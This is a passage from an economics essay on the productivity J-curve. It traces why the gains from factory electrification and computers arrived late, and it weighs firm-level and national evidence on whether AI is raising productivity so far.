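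Neither comparison accounts for a monopoly that grows along with the firm's R&D. The value of R&D also varies widely from year to year, roughly in line with the stock market, which is hard to explain if that value measures only the training and redesign that R&D requires. More importantly, these checks concern R&D, which produces almost no error, while the 15.9 per cent depends on the study's assumed multiplier of ten for hardware and software.

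The size of the gap depends heavily on the multiplier. A multiplier of ten implies nine hidden dollars for each recorded dollar and gives the gap of 15.9 per cent. A multiplier of five implies four hidden dollars, which would shrink the gap to about 7 per cent, and a multiplier of three implies two, which would shrink it to about 3 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried these lower multipliers and found that the gap due to software was still noticeable and growing.

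A multiplier of ten also looks high compared with WIPO's estimates, which add up what firms spend. Software investment is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so a multiplier of ten implies hidden investment worth about 18 per cent of GDP from software alone. WIPO puts all the intangible investment missing from official figures at roughly 8 per cent of GDP. Some difference is to be expected, because WIPO covers 29 economies and its estimates probably miss some of the output that firms lose through disruption. But a difference this large suggests that the share-price method is measuring something besides the cost of reorganizing.

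The direction of the error is more certain than its size. As long as the multiplier is above one and fairly stable, official figures understate growth in years when investment grows faster than capital and overstate it when investment grows more slowly. Share prices do not affect that comparison. But if investors' optimism about AI doubled the multiplier within a few years, the method would show a surge in hidden investment that had not happened.

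The five-country study has a related weakness. In several cases the market valued a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which, taken literally, means negative hidden investment. Bounfour and colleagues treat these values as anomalies, perhaps caused by inefficient markets, and replace them with the five-country average. They keep values above a dollar, so the procedure is biased towards finding hidden assets. Their conclusions did not change when they set the low values to exactly a dollar instead.

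Belgian evidence that does not rely on share prices is more convincing. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, uses records of transactions between businesses to measure what Belgian firms spent on software, R&D, design, training and organization capital. It also finds a J-curve within firms. This supports the basic mechanism, but we cannot use it to determine whether the American multiplier should be three or ten.

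### Hidden gains and late gains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the J-curve as a mismeasurement of productivity. They treat the time firms need to install a new technology and reorganize around it as a separate explanation for weak productivity. The two often occur together, because the same redesign project takes time and goes unrecorded, but they have very different consequences for an AI takeoff.

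If statisticians could record every hour the insurer spends on its new process, the dip in productivity would disappear from the figures. A customer whose freezer had failed in a storm would still wait four days for a payment until the new process was ready. Mismeasurement hides gains but does not delay them, so correcting it would give economists a more accurate picture of AI's effects without changing them.

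Real delay occurs because the new assets take time to build and adjustment costs rise with speed. The insurer's redesign took ten people a year. In theory, 50 people could do it in about ten weeks, but the insurer would settle half as many claims during that time, and it couldn't test the process on a full storm season, however many staff it used. A sensible insurer therefore goes more slowly, and an economy of firms that do the same takes longer to benefit from AI.

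The share-price method cannot separate training from disruption. A multiplier of three may mean that each dollar of software comes with two dollars of training that will be useful for years, two dollars' worth of disruption, or a mixture. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put both into *λ*, which is reasonable for correcting the productivity figures. But the difference matters a great deal for the speed of a takeoff. If the cost of training each person doesn't rise with the number trained at once, a firm can train many people quickly, whereas disruption that gets worse with speed is a reason to spread the change over years.

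The depth of the dip also doesn't indicate how long the delay will be. An AI company that rebuilt its programming work around AI within a few months might show a large measurement error and hardly any delay. A firm that put off reorganizing for ten years would show no dip, because it would have diverted no staff from production. The flat curves for France and Japan are therefore poor evidence that firms there adapt quickly. If Bounfour and colleagues are right about cautious managers, the flat curves may instead reflect slow adaptation.

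This kind of error could also conceal only so much growth. To hide ten points of annual TFP growth, hidden investment would have to equal half of recorded output and grow 20 points faster than capital. The largest error in the five-country study is 1.6 points. Hidden investment could easily obscure the early effects of AI, when the gains are a fraction of a point a year, but growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year would show up even in very poor statistics. If such growth does not appear once AI can produce it, the more likely explanation is that firms have not yet put AI to use.

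## What delayed the gains from electricity and computers

American factories first used electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers had spread through large firms by the 1970s, yet American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Both delays had several causes, some of which, such as a lack of power lines, would not hold back software delivered over the internet.

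### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs this system and its replacement from engineers' reports of the time. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Belts ran between floors through holes that also let fires spread.

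At first manufacturers simply put an electric motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the building, the position of the looms and the weavers' work stayed the same.

In the 1890s some firms began to use group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The short shafts could point in any direction, which gave architects more freedom. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts from a central shaft. Managers could also put machines for related operations in one shop and stop that shop while the others kept running.

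Unit drive, with one motor per machine, removed the overhead shafts. Roofs no longer had to carry them, so buildings could be lighter, with skylights and travelling cranes where the belts had been. Firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials. They could also move a machine or add a department without rehanging shafts. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its floor area.

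Fuel savings were minor compared with the gains in output. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of those costs. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers had electrified early and were presumably pleased with the results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

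Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. These figures measure horsepower, so a large motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as many small motors in a redesigned factory. Nobody collected national figures on which system factories used, but Devine infers from technical debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the most common system only around the 1920s.

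Productivity growth also rose sharply in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that manufacturing TFP grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few separate inventions.

Electrification probably explains only part of the jump. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites growth-accounting studies that attribute between a quarter and half of the decade's manufacturing TFP growth to it, or roughly 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) describes another explanation, from the business historian Alfred Chandler, which is that large firms with salaried managers had learned to coordinate the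 flow of goods between their own mines, factories and warehouses. In five years, Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4. This was also a reorganization, but much of it did not depend on where the motors were.

### What happened at individual mills

Damron used state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina to test whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive, which national figures cannot show. The reports cover 1905 to 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. He compared the change in productivity at mills that electrified with the change at mills that did not, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a better manager. Electrification raised labour productivity by about 10 per cent and TFP by about 9 per cent.

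Electrified mills also had more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but these differences explain little of the gain. Damron therefore credits the rearrangement of machines, though this is an inference because the state reports did not record floor plans.

His comparison of full and partial electrification supports it. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it compares different mills, and the mixed mills were also much larger. Still, one would expect this pattern if the old shafts prevented mills from making full use of their new motors.

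A 10 per cent gain is far below the rise of about two-thirds in manufacturing TFP over the 1920s. Either cotton mills gained less than other factories, or much of the national rise came from other sources.

### Where the forty years went

The forty-year wait between the first motors and the surge of the 1920s had at least four causes: expensive power, old factories that still worked, missing know-how and unfavourable economic conditions. These causes overlapped, so any division of the wait among them is approximate.

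For the first twenty years, most factories could not buy cheap electricity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, dates the main technical components of a general supply system to about 1902 or 1903. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. At these rates, the price in 1920 would be about four-fifths lower than in 1892.

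In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue that the main barrier was the price and supply of power rather than the need to reorganize. Using census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, they measured how much faster productivity grew in power-intensive industries than in industries that needed little power. They compared this gap between counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and counties further away. Being near a plant gave power-intensive industries an advantage of about 4 per cent in labour productivity by 1900 and 11 per cent by 1920.

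These industries also bought more capital per worker and changed their mix of occupations within about ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, the gains appeared only in 1930, as in older studies. The long national delay may therefore reflect a mix of quick gains in places with cheap power and no gains elsewhere.

This is good evidence that factories don't always need decades to reorganize, though it doesn't show that they reorganized fully at once. The advantage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1920, which could reflect cheaper power, gradual learning or both. The method also measures only differences between industries, so it would miss any gain that electricity brought to all of them. County averages also don't show what happened inside individual factories.

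Old factories were a second cause of the delay. A steam engine and its shafts could run for decades, and few owners would scrap them early. David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. The mills Damron studied allow a check on this explanation, because new mills had no old equipment to replace. Electricity became the usual choice for new mills before it was the norm across all mills, and after 1915 new mills overwhelmingly opened with it.

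Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of these had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified. Old factories and missing power lines thus both delayed adoption within one industry in one state. Established regions were also slower to adopt electricity. In 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their power from utilities, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the textile industry was older.

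A third cause was that manufacturers did not yet know how to use motors well. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines. Separate motors often required five to seven times as much total capacity as a single motor driving a group, which could be fairly small because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Machine makers also had to adapt their products. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

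Engineers were already debating unit drive by 1895, but it took longer to redesign the machines and learn which arrangement suited which factory. Devine does not estimate how many years this added. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

Finally, economic conditions after the First World War favoured rebuilding. High investment meant more new factories. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and new laws then restricted it. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so a layout that saved labour was worth more.

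The war may also have postponed investment, in which case some of the American surge in productivity growth was catching up. David and Wright compare the United States with Japan, where manufacturing TFP growth rose less abruptly, from 2.2 per cent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s.

Judging by the dates, expensive power could account for most of the delay up to about 1903. Power became much cheaper between then and about 1920, so old buildings, unsuitable machines and the war probably explain more of the remaining delay. The adoption lag at a typical factory, counted from when electricity became profitable to use, was therefore probably closer to twenty years than forty, and shorter still at factories near a hydroelectric plant.

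### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. On a measure David cites, American TFP grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

The simplest explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In 1979 they provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses obtained from their equipment, a share that rose to 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Daniel Sichel calculated what this meant for growth. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year and software by about 15 per cent, but they earned only about 0.9 and 0.7 per cent of total income. Multiplying each share by the asset's growth gives their combined contribution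 to output growth:

(0.9% × 17) + (0.7% × 15) ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

A technology can therefore spread quickly and still add little to national growth while it is a small part of the economy, even if no firm has trouble using it. David accepts the arithmetic but points out that it does not explain why TFP growth fell so far.

His own explanation, first set out around 1990, compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Firms often added personal computers to their existing mainframes and used them as little more than terminals, much as earlier manufacturers had added electric motors to factories full of drive shafts. The new machines produced better-looking documents but did little to change how people worked together. Staff also spent time learning to use them and fixing them.

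The economist Jack Triplett objected that electricity was a poor guide to computers because computer prices had fallen so much faster. David replied with Sichel's estimate that computer services, which include software as well as hardware, became 7.9 per cent cheaper each year from 1987 to 1993, close to the rate at which electricity prices fell after 1902. Triplett thought the estimate was too low, while David thought that increasingly bulky software had used up much of the computers' extra speed.

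Their disagreement matters less if reorganization was the main expense. Cheaper hardware does not make it easier to agree on a new division of work, so even if prices fell faster, a firm could still have nearly the same adjustment to make.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the two decades before 1995 and by about 3 per cent a year from then until 2004. The faster growth looked like the delayed gains from computers that David had considered possible, but some of it came from making computers rather than using them. Productivity in chip and computer factories was rising very quickly, which would have raised national productivity even if no customers had reorganized their work.

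Robert Gordon, an economist known for his doubts about the computer age, argued in 2000 that the revival in productivity growth was almost entirely confined to the manufacture of durable goods, a category that includes computers. He found no revival in the other 88 per cent of the private economy. But his figures stopped in 1999. Productivity growth stayed high after the technology boom collapsed in 2000, and industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade, contributed much of it. The revival probably includes some of what firms gained by reorganizing around computers, but its total size is not a measure of that gain.

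Studies of individual firms avoid this problem because they can restrict their samples to firms that use computers. In *Intangible Assets*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) examined more than a thousand large American firms from 1987 to 1997. Using the same share-price reasoning as the later J-curve work, they found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with up to 11.8 dollars of market value, and they attributed most of the value above one dollar to unrecorded assets.

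The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 4 to 20 dollars. This imprecision affects the J-curve calculations, which assume a multiplier of ten based partly on this study. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers, in which case some of the 11.8 dollars reflects management that was already good.

The same study also found that firms that combined computers with decentralized work, such as self-managing teams, had a higher market value than one would predict by adding their separate effects. Investors' enthusiasm for computers would not by itself produce that pattern.

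Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found a similar pattern in productivity, a measure that does not depend on share prices. They surveyed managers at some 300 large American firms in 1995 and 1996 about how they organized work, and matched the answers to data on computers and output from 1987 to 1994. Firms with more computers tended to give staff more authority over their own work and employ more educated people, and computers were associated with higher productivity in firms that had made these changes. But the survey recorded each firm's organization only once, so it cannot show how long the reorganization took or whether it came before the productivity gain.

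Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, came closer to isolating the effect of organization. They studied workplaces in Britain between 1995 and 2003 and found that American-owned ones got more output from their computers than workplaces owned by other multinationals. Workplaces also became better at using computers after an American firm bought them, but not after another foreign multinational did. In a separate sample of European firms, the American advantage came mainly from how firms hired, paid, promoted and dismissed staff. They estimated that these practices could account for roughly half of the gap between American and European productivity growth from 1995 to 2004.

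This is the strongest of the three studies for judging what caused the delays. The workplaces in the British data could all buy the same computers under the same laws, so a lack of supply cannot explain why some used them better. American multinationals may have bought workplaces that were about to improve anyway, although it is not obvious why other multinationals would have chosen less well.

### How much two cases can show

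Electricity and computers are only two technologies, and economists picked them partly because their delays were puzzling. The similarities between them are also easy to exaggerate. David calculates that the share of factory power from motors inside the plant grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, while computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. But he warns that such matches are probably coincidences and that the past does not determine how quickly computers will spread.

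A long delay is not enough to show that firms were reorganizing. Devine argues that replacing water wheels with steam engines required far less change in factory design than electrification did. Yet steam also spread slowly because owners had already sunk money into water power, according to work by Hornbeck and colleagues that Damron cites.

Differences within each case are more informative than the number of cases. Much of the printing industry switched quickly to unit drive, and most of its power was electric by 1900, while cotton mills a few miles from a power line might not switch for another twenty years. An average delay of forty years hides these differences, and the delay with AI could well vary similarly between industries.

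### Which causes apply to software delivered over the internet

AI models that firms rent over the internet avoid some of these causes of delay and share others.

| Cause of delay | What it meant for a factory | Counterpart for AI software |
|---|---|---|
| No local supply | Generating its own power or doing without | Very little where there is a good internet connection |
| High price | Electricity about five times as expensive in 1892 as in 1920 | Partial: some uses may still cost too much |
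| Old equipment that still works | Keeping the steam engine and its shafts | Partial: old software and records remain in use |
| Machines designed for the old system | Waiting for makers to redesign lathes and looms | Partial: AI can use some programs designed for people |
| A large initial payment | Buying motors and wiring, perhaps a new building | Small for the software, but training and redesign still cost money |
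| Not knowing how to reorganize | Years of trying different layouts | Yes |
| Unfavourable economic conditions | Less reason to rebuild when labour was cheap or investment low | Yes |

The first row shows why a large part of electricity's delay does not apply to AI. In North Carolina, a hydroelectric plant made factories more likely to electrify only if they were within about 30 kilometres of it. An insurer in a small town can use the same AI model as one in a capital city on the day the model is released. If expensive and unavailable power caused half of electricity's forty-year delay, forty years is a poor starting point for estimating AI's adoption lag.

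Old equipment may also delay the gains from AI, though the parallel is less obvious. An insurer has no steam engine to replace and can cancel a software subscription far more easily than sell a factory, but its policy records may sit in a 1980s database that only a few employees understand. David notes that firms kept adding to their old mainframe software for decades without rewriting it to take advantage of faster machines. An insurer may likewise run AI alongside its old system and pay for both, like a cotton mill with one electric motor and one water wheel.

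Of the earlier causes of delay, the lack of know-how has the closest counterpart in AI, since an insurer that rents a model must still work out how to reorganize around it. This knowledge could spread faster than it did in the 1900s, because AI suppliers can work with many customers at once and have a strong incentive to help them. Electric utilities had that incentive too. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide engineering and installation for free, because a factory that reorganized around electricity would keep buying it.

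## What firms and national statistics show for AI so far

The most detailed evidence on how AI changes a firm's productivity comes from American factories between 2012 and 2021. Those that used more AI became slightly less productive at first, and the firms that survived grew a little faster than others later. There is less evidence from the years since language models arrived, and it is less consistent. National productivity growth has picked up, but economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI.

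### American factories before language models

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two Census Bureau datasets. One is a compulsory 2021 survey of factory managers, with answers from about 28,500 plants. The other compares about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, with tax records showing their growth through 2021.

All of this predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The managers were reporting on systems such as cameras that spot defects, software that predicts machine failures and automated vehicles that carry parts. Only 23 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, and it covered about 8 per cent of production.

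Plants that adopt AI tend to be large, so a simple comparison overstates AI's benefit. Plants with more AI produced about 10 per cent more before any adjustment for size. This advantage disappeared when McElheran and colleagues compared plants of the same size and industry, and it became a small shortfall when they also accounted for equipment, management practices and staff education. They estimated the early effect in three ways. Each figure below is the effect of raising AI use by one standard deviation, a common unit for how much plants or firms differ from one another.

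| What they compared | Early effect on productivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI in 2021 | 1.3% lower | Less productive plants may have been keener to adopt AI |
| Plants whose managers did and did not report a lack of AI expertise | 44% lower | The method magnifies any other difference between these plants about twelvefold |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower | Firms already in decline may have turned to AI |

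The second figure would mean that AI nearly halved a plant's productivity. To estimate it, McElheran and colleagues needed a reason for using AI that was unrelated to how well a plant was run. They used managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and produced about 6 per cent less per worker. If the extra AI caused that entire shortfall, an increase of one full standard deviation in AI use would reduce output per worker by just over half (in logarithms, −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77). Accounting for equipment lowers the estimated loss to 44 per cent.

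The calculation fails if the managers' answers reflect anything else that affects productivity. For example, managers who have studied AI closely may be better at running a plant and also more aware of the expertise they lack. McElheran and colleagues checked workshops that make small custom orders and companies with a single plant, two groups in which the answers did not predict AI use. The answers did not clearly predict productivity in these groups either, which is reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise enough to also be compatible with a 6 per cent shortfall.

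Even if the method is sound, its result applies only to the plants that adopted AI only because expertise was no obstacle, about 3 per cent of the total. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitized. A loss of 1 or 2 per cent is a better estimate for the typical plant.

The same method suggests what went wrong. Plants that used more AI accumulated about $2.9 million of extra unfinished goods, had about 50 per cent more robots and employed about 40 per cent fewer people. These estimates deserve as much caution as the 44 per cent, but they suggest that the disruption was real, because a dip caused purely by assets missing from the accounts would not leave plants with more unfinished goods.

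Some gains came later. Between 2017 and 2021, employment grew 0.8 percentage points more at firms that had started with one standard deviation more AI, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. Their labour productivity grew 0.3 percentage points more. At that rate, a firm whose productivity had fallen 2 per cent by 2017 would have recovered only about a sixth of the loss by 2021. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. It probably also overstates the gains from AI, because it leaves out firms that closed before 2021.

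The study by McElheran and colleagues shows a dip and the beginning of a rise, but not when, or whether, the average adopter came out ahead. They say that they cannot locate the turning point with their data, and that their estimates of the later gains are less reliable than those of the early losses.

### Why older plants lost more

Nearly all of the loss in 2021 was at plants more than 25 years old, and younger plants showed no clear loss. The comparison of firms over time, which does not depend on managers' answers about expertise, also found an early gain for firms younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones. Because the two methods agree on age, its effect is more believable than the size of the average loss.

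McElheran and colleagues' proposed explanation is that older plants had more to lose. Over decades, a factory builds up routines for finding and fixing problems. In one car plant that earlier researchers studied, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the work of everyone in a similar position. Such routines need little technology and are part of the plant's organization capital.

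When older plants adopted AI, they tended to abandon some of these routines. Fewer of them had ordinary workers review performance figures, and fewer workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues combined the size of these changes with earlier experimental evidence on how much such practices raise productivity, and estimated that abandoning the routines accounted for roughly half of the older plants' losses.

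This changes the usual account of the J-curve, in which a firm gives up output now to build an asset it will use later. In adopting AI, the older plants also seem to have destroyed an asset they already had. Unlike time spent on training, that loss brings no later benefit, so some of the dip might be avoidable.

The factory figures are a poor guide to how much an insurer would lose by renting a language model, because it has no robots to install and no stock of unfinished goods. But it could lose routines in the same way. If it cancels a weekly meeting where claims handlers compare suspicious cases because software now flags fraud, it may stop learning about new kinds of fraud that the software misses.

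### Recent gains and what executives perceive

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured each firm's AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills, ranging from machine learning to generative AI and agents. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. The gains came from AI jobs that Babina and colleagues classified as building organization capital, based on workers' job descriptions.

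The timing fits a J-curve, in which years of investment precede the gains, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that AI was not very useful to most firms until about 2022. The association also does not prove that AI caused the gains, since firms that expect to grow may hire more AI specialists. A measure based on hiring provides little information about firms that only rent AI, which is how most firms seem to use it.

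Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) mainly study rented AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, about the effects of AI on their own firms. Most firms were spending little. The median planned AI budget for 2026 was $12,500 among firms with fewer than 500 employees and $300,000 among larger firms. More than half of the spending was on subscriptions, services and training.

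The survey measured productivity twice. It asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and on average they put the gain in 2025 at 1.7 per cent in smaller firms and 2.1 per cent in larger ones. It also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the second from the first gives an implied gain:

implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

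By that measure the average gain was 0.6 per cent in 2025, but executives' forecasts implied 1.8 per cent for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues interpret the gap as a J-curve, in which staff work faster before the firm earns more. They point out that the gain executives perceived in 2025 is close to the one their forecasts imply for 2026, which suggests a lag of about a year.

The one-year lag is much shorter than the lag in the factory study, where firms were still recovering after four years. Some difference is plausible because a firm that buys subscriptions has far less to rebuild than one that reorganizes a production line. But the one-year lag depends on a forecast, and executives who overestimate AI's effect on output per worker may also overestimate next year's revenue.

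The gap has other possible explanations. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time produces more per hour, but the firm earns nothing extra unless the accountant does something valuable with the time saved. Otherwise, the gain may never reach revenue. The answers are also coarse, because executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which Baslandze and colleagues then converted to midpoints.

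Even the 0.6 per cent may overstate what the economy gained. The largest gains were at firms that invested in AI to improve products or reach more customers. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls. Each executive knows only their own firm's side of that exchange, which may leave the country as a whole no more productive.

### Profits at large listed companies

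Company accounts provide evidence of AI's gains that doesn't depend on executives' impressions. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 of the largest listed American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply embedded across the business), based on what the company wrote about AI in its annual report to regulators. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5 and 10 per cent scored 4. About two-thirds of these were technology companies.

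They then compared each company's results at different stages of adoption with its results before adopting AI, after removing changes that affected all companies in the same year.

| Stage of adoption | Profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring AI | 1.1 points lower* | 4% lower |
| Using it in specific products or processes | 1.7 points lower* | 5% lower |
| Using it in production, with financial results expected | 2.8 points higher* | 3% lower* |
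| Deeply integrated | 5.7 points higher | 3% lower* |

\* Too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Yu and colleagues describe the profit figures as a J-curve. The evidence is stronger for the upper part of the curve, because deep adopters still have higher margins when compared only with other companies in the same sector and year. The dip is statistically clear only for companies outside technology that use AI in specific products or processes, and even that result is no longer clear in the within-sector comparison.

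The dip in margin also looks too large for AI to be the main cause. The median company in the sample has 20,000 employees, which implies about $11 billion in annual revenue at a typical $550,000 per employee. A margin 1.7 points lower would cost it nearly $190 million a year, a large amount for projects whose financial results it does not yet emphasize. Companies under pressure for other reasons may be more inclined to try AI or to write about it.

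Yu and colleagues report no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, but this is accurate only for the two most advanced stages of adoption. In the two early stages, revenue per employee is clearly lower, by 4 to 5 per cent, so there is a dip but no later gain. Higher profits without higher revenue per employee could mean that AI reduces other costs, or that companies with growing profits can afford more AI. Yu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and do not show what AI caused.

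Only 19 of the study's companies outside technology had reached the deepest stage of AI adoption, so a few unusual ones can change the results. Most of an apparent link between deep adoption and lower market value came from two companies whose share prices fell for unrelated reasons.

### How many firms use AI

National effects also depend on how many firms use AI, and most American firms still do not. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey in late April 2026, 19.8 per cent of firms said they had used AI in any part of their business during the previous two weeks, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite. Twenty-three per cent expected to be using it within six months. Use was more common among firms with at least 250 employees, at 35.3 per cent a month earlier, and in information services, at 45 per cent.

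Part of the apparent doubling in firms' AI use over six months comes from a change in the survey question. In October 2025, when 10 per cent of firms reported using AI, the question covered only the production of goods and services. The bureau broadened it in November to include any business function. Under the old wording, use rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the following year.

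These rates count a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Among the large listed companies, where AI use is more common than average, only about one in five used it in production or more deeply in 2025. Most firms have therefore not reached the point where the larger gains should begin under the J-curve account.

### The dispute over the 2025 and 2026 figures

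In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the American economy had begun to move from investing in AI to gaining from it. His main evidence was labour productivity growth of about 2.7 per cent in 2025, well above the average of the previous decade. He co-wrote both the J-curve theory and the factory study, so he was in effect claiming that the rise he had predicted was now visible.

The official estimate for 2025, cited earlier, is lower than this figure, at 2.2 per cent for private business outside farming. Even a single year near 2.7 per cent would not have been new, since Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported the same growth rate for 2024. Only 0.8 points of the 2.2 was TFP growth, and some of the rest reflects the new data centres themselves.

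Growth has stayed fairly strong since then. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official quarterly release, labour productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. The first estimate, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision, made within weeks, is half the size of the entire gain that executives' answers imply for 2025. Compared with the previous quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly rates vary too widely to be much evidence of a trend.

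Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. This improvement only returns growth to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 per cent.

Federal Reserve staff are more cautious than Brynjolfsson. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

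In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But they also find that a few industries account for most of the gains, and that differences in AI use explain little of the change in how much each industry contributes.

Other comparisons between industries are somewhat more favourable to AI. Syverson (2026), another co-author of the J-curve theory, compared each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth. Contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but he could not confidently rule out chance. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector, which includes software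 companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Manufacturing productivity, by contrast, fell by 0.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter.

Fast growth in the information sector is hard to interpret because gains from producing AI can look like gains from using it. The computer boom of the 1990s raised the same difficulty. Software companies both sell and use AI, so their output per hour would rise with demand for AI products even if their customers gained nothing. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out that national accounts have no line for AI, so they cannot easily distinguish between these two kinds of gains. In the paper's baseline estimate, which measures AI's effects indirectly, AI does raise productivity.

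The evidence up to 2025 favours the Federal Reserve staff's view. Much of the pickup in growth came too early or in the wrong industries for AI to explain it, and too few firms had integrated AI deeply. But an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily have gone undetected. If executives' answers for 2025 were right and none of the gain came at other firms' expense, AI would have added 0.6 points to growth that year, nearly all of the difference between 2.2 per cent and the previous cycle's 1.5. That still would not explain why growth was already faster before 2025.

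### Evidence that would count against a J-curve

Both sides of this dispute can cite the J-curve. Weak productivity growth can be read as a sign that firms are still investing in reorganization, and strong growth as a sign that the investment has begun to yield returns. Because the J-curve fits either result, neither is evidence for it.

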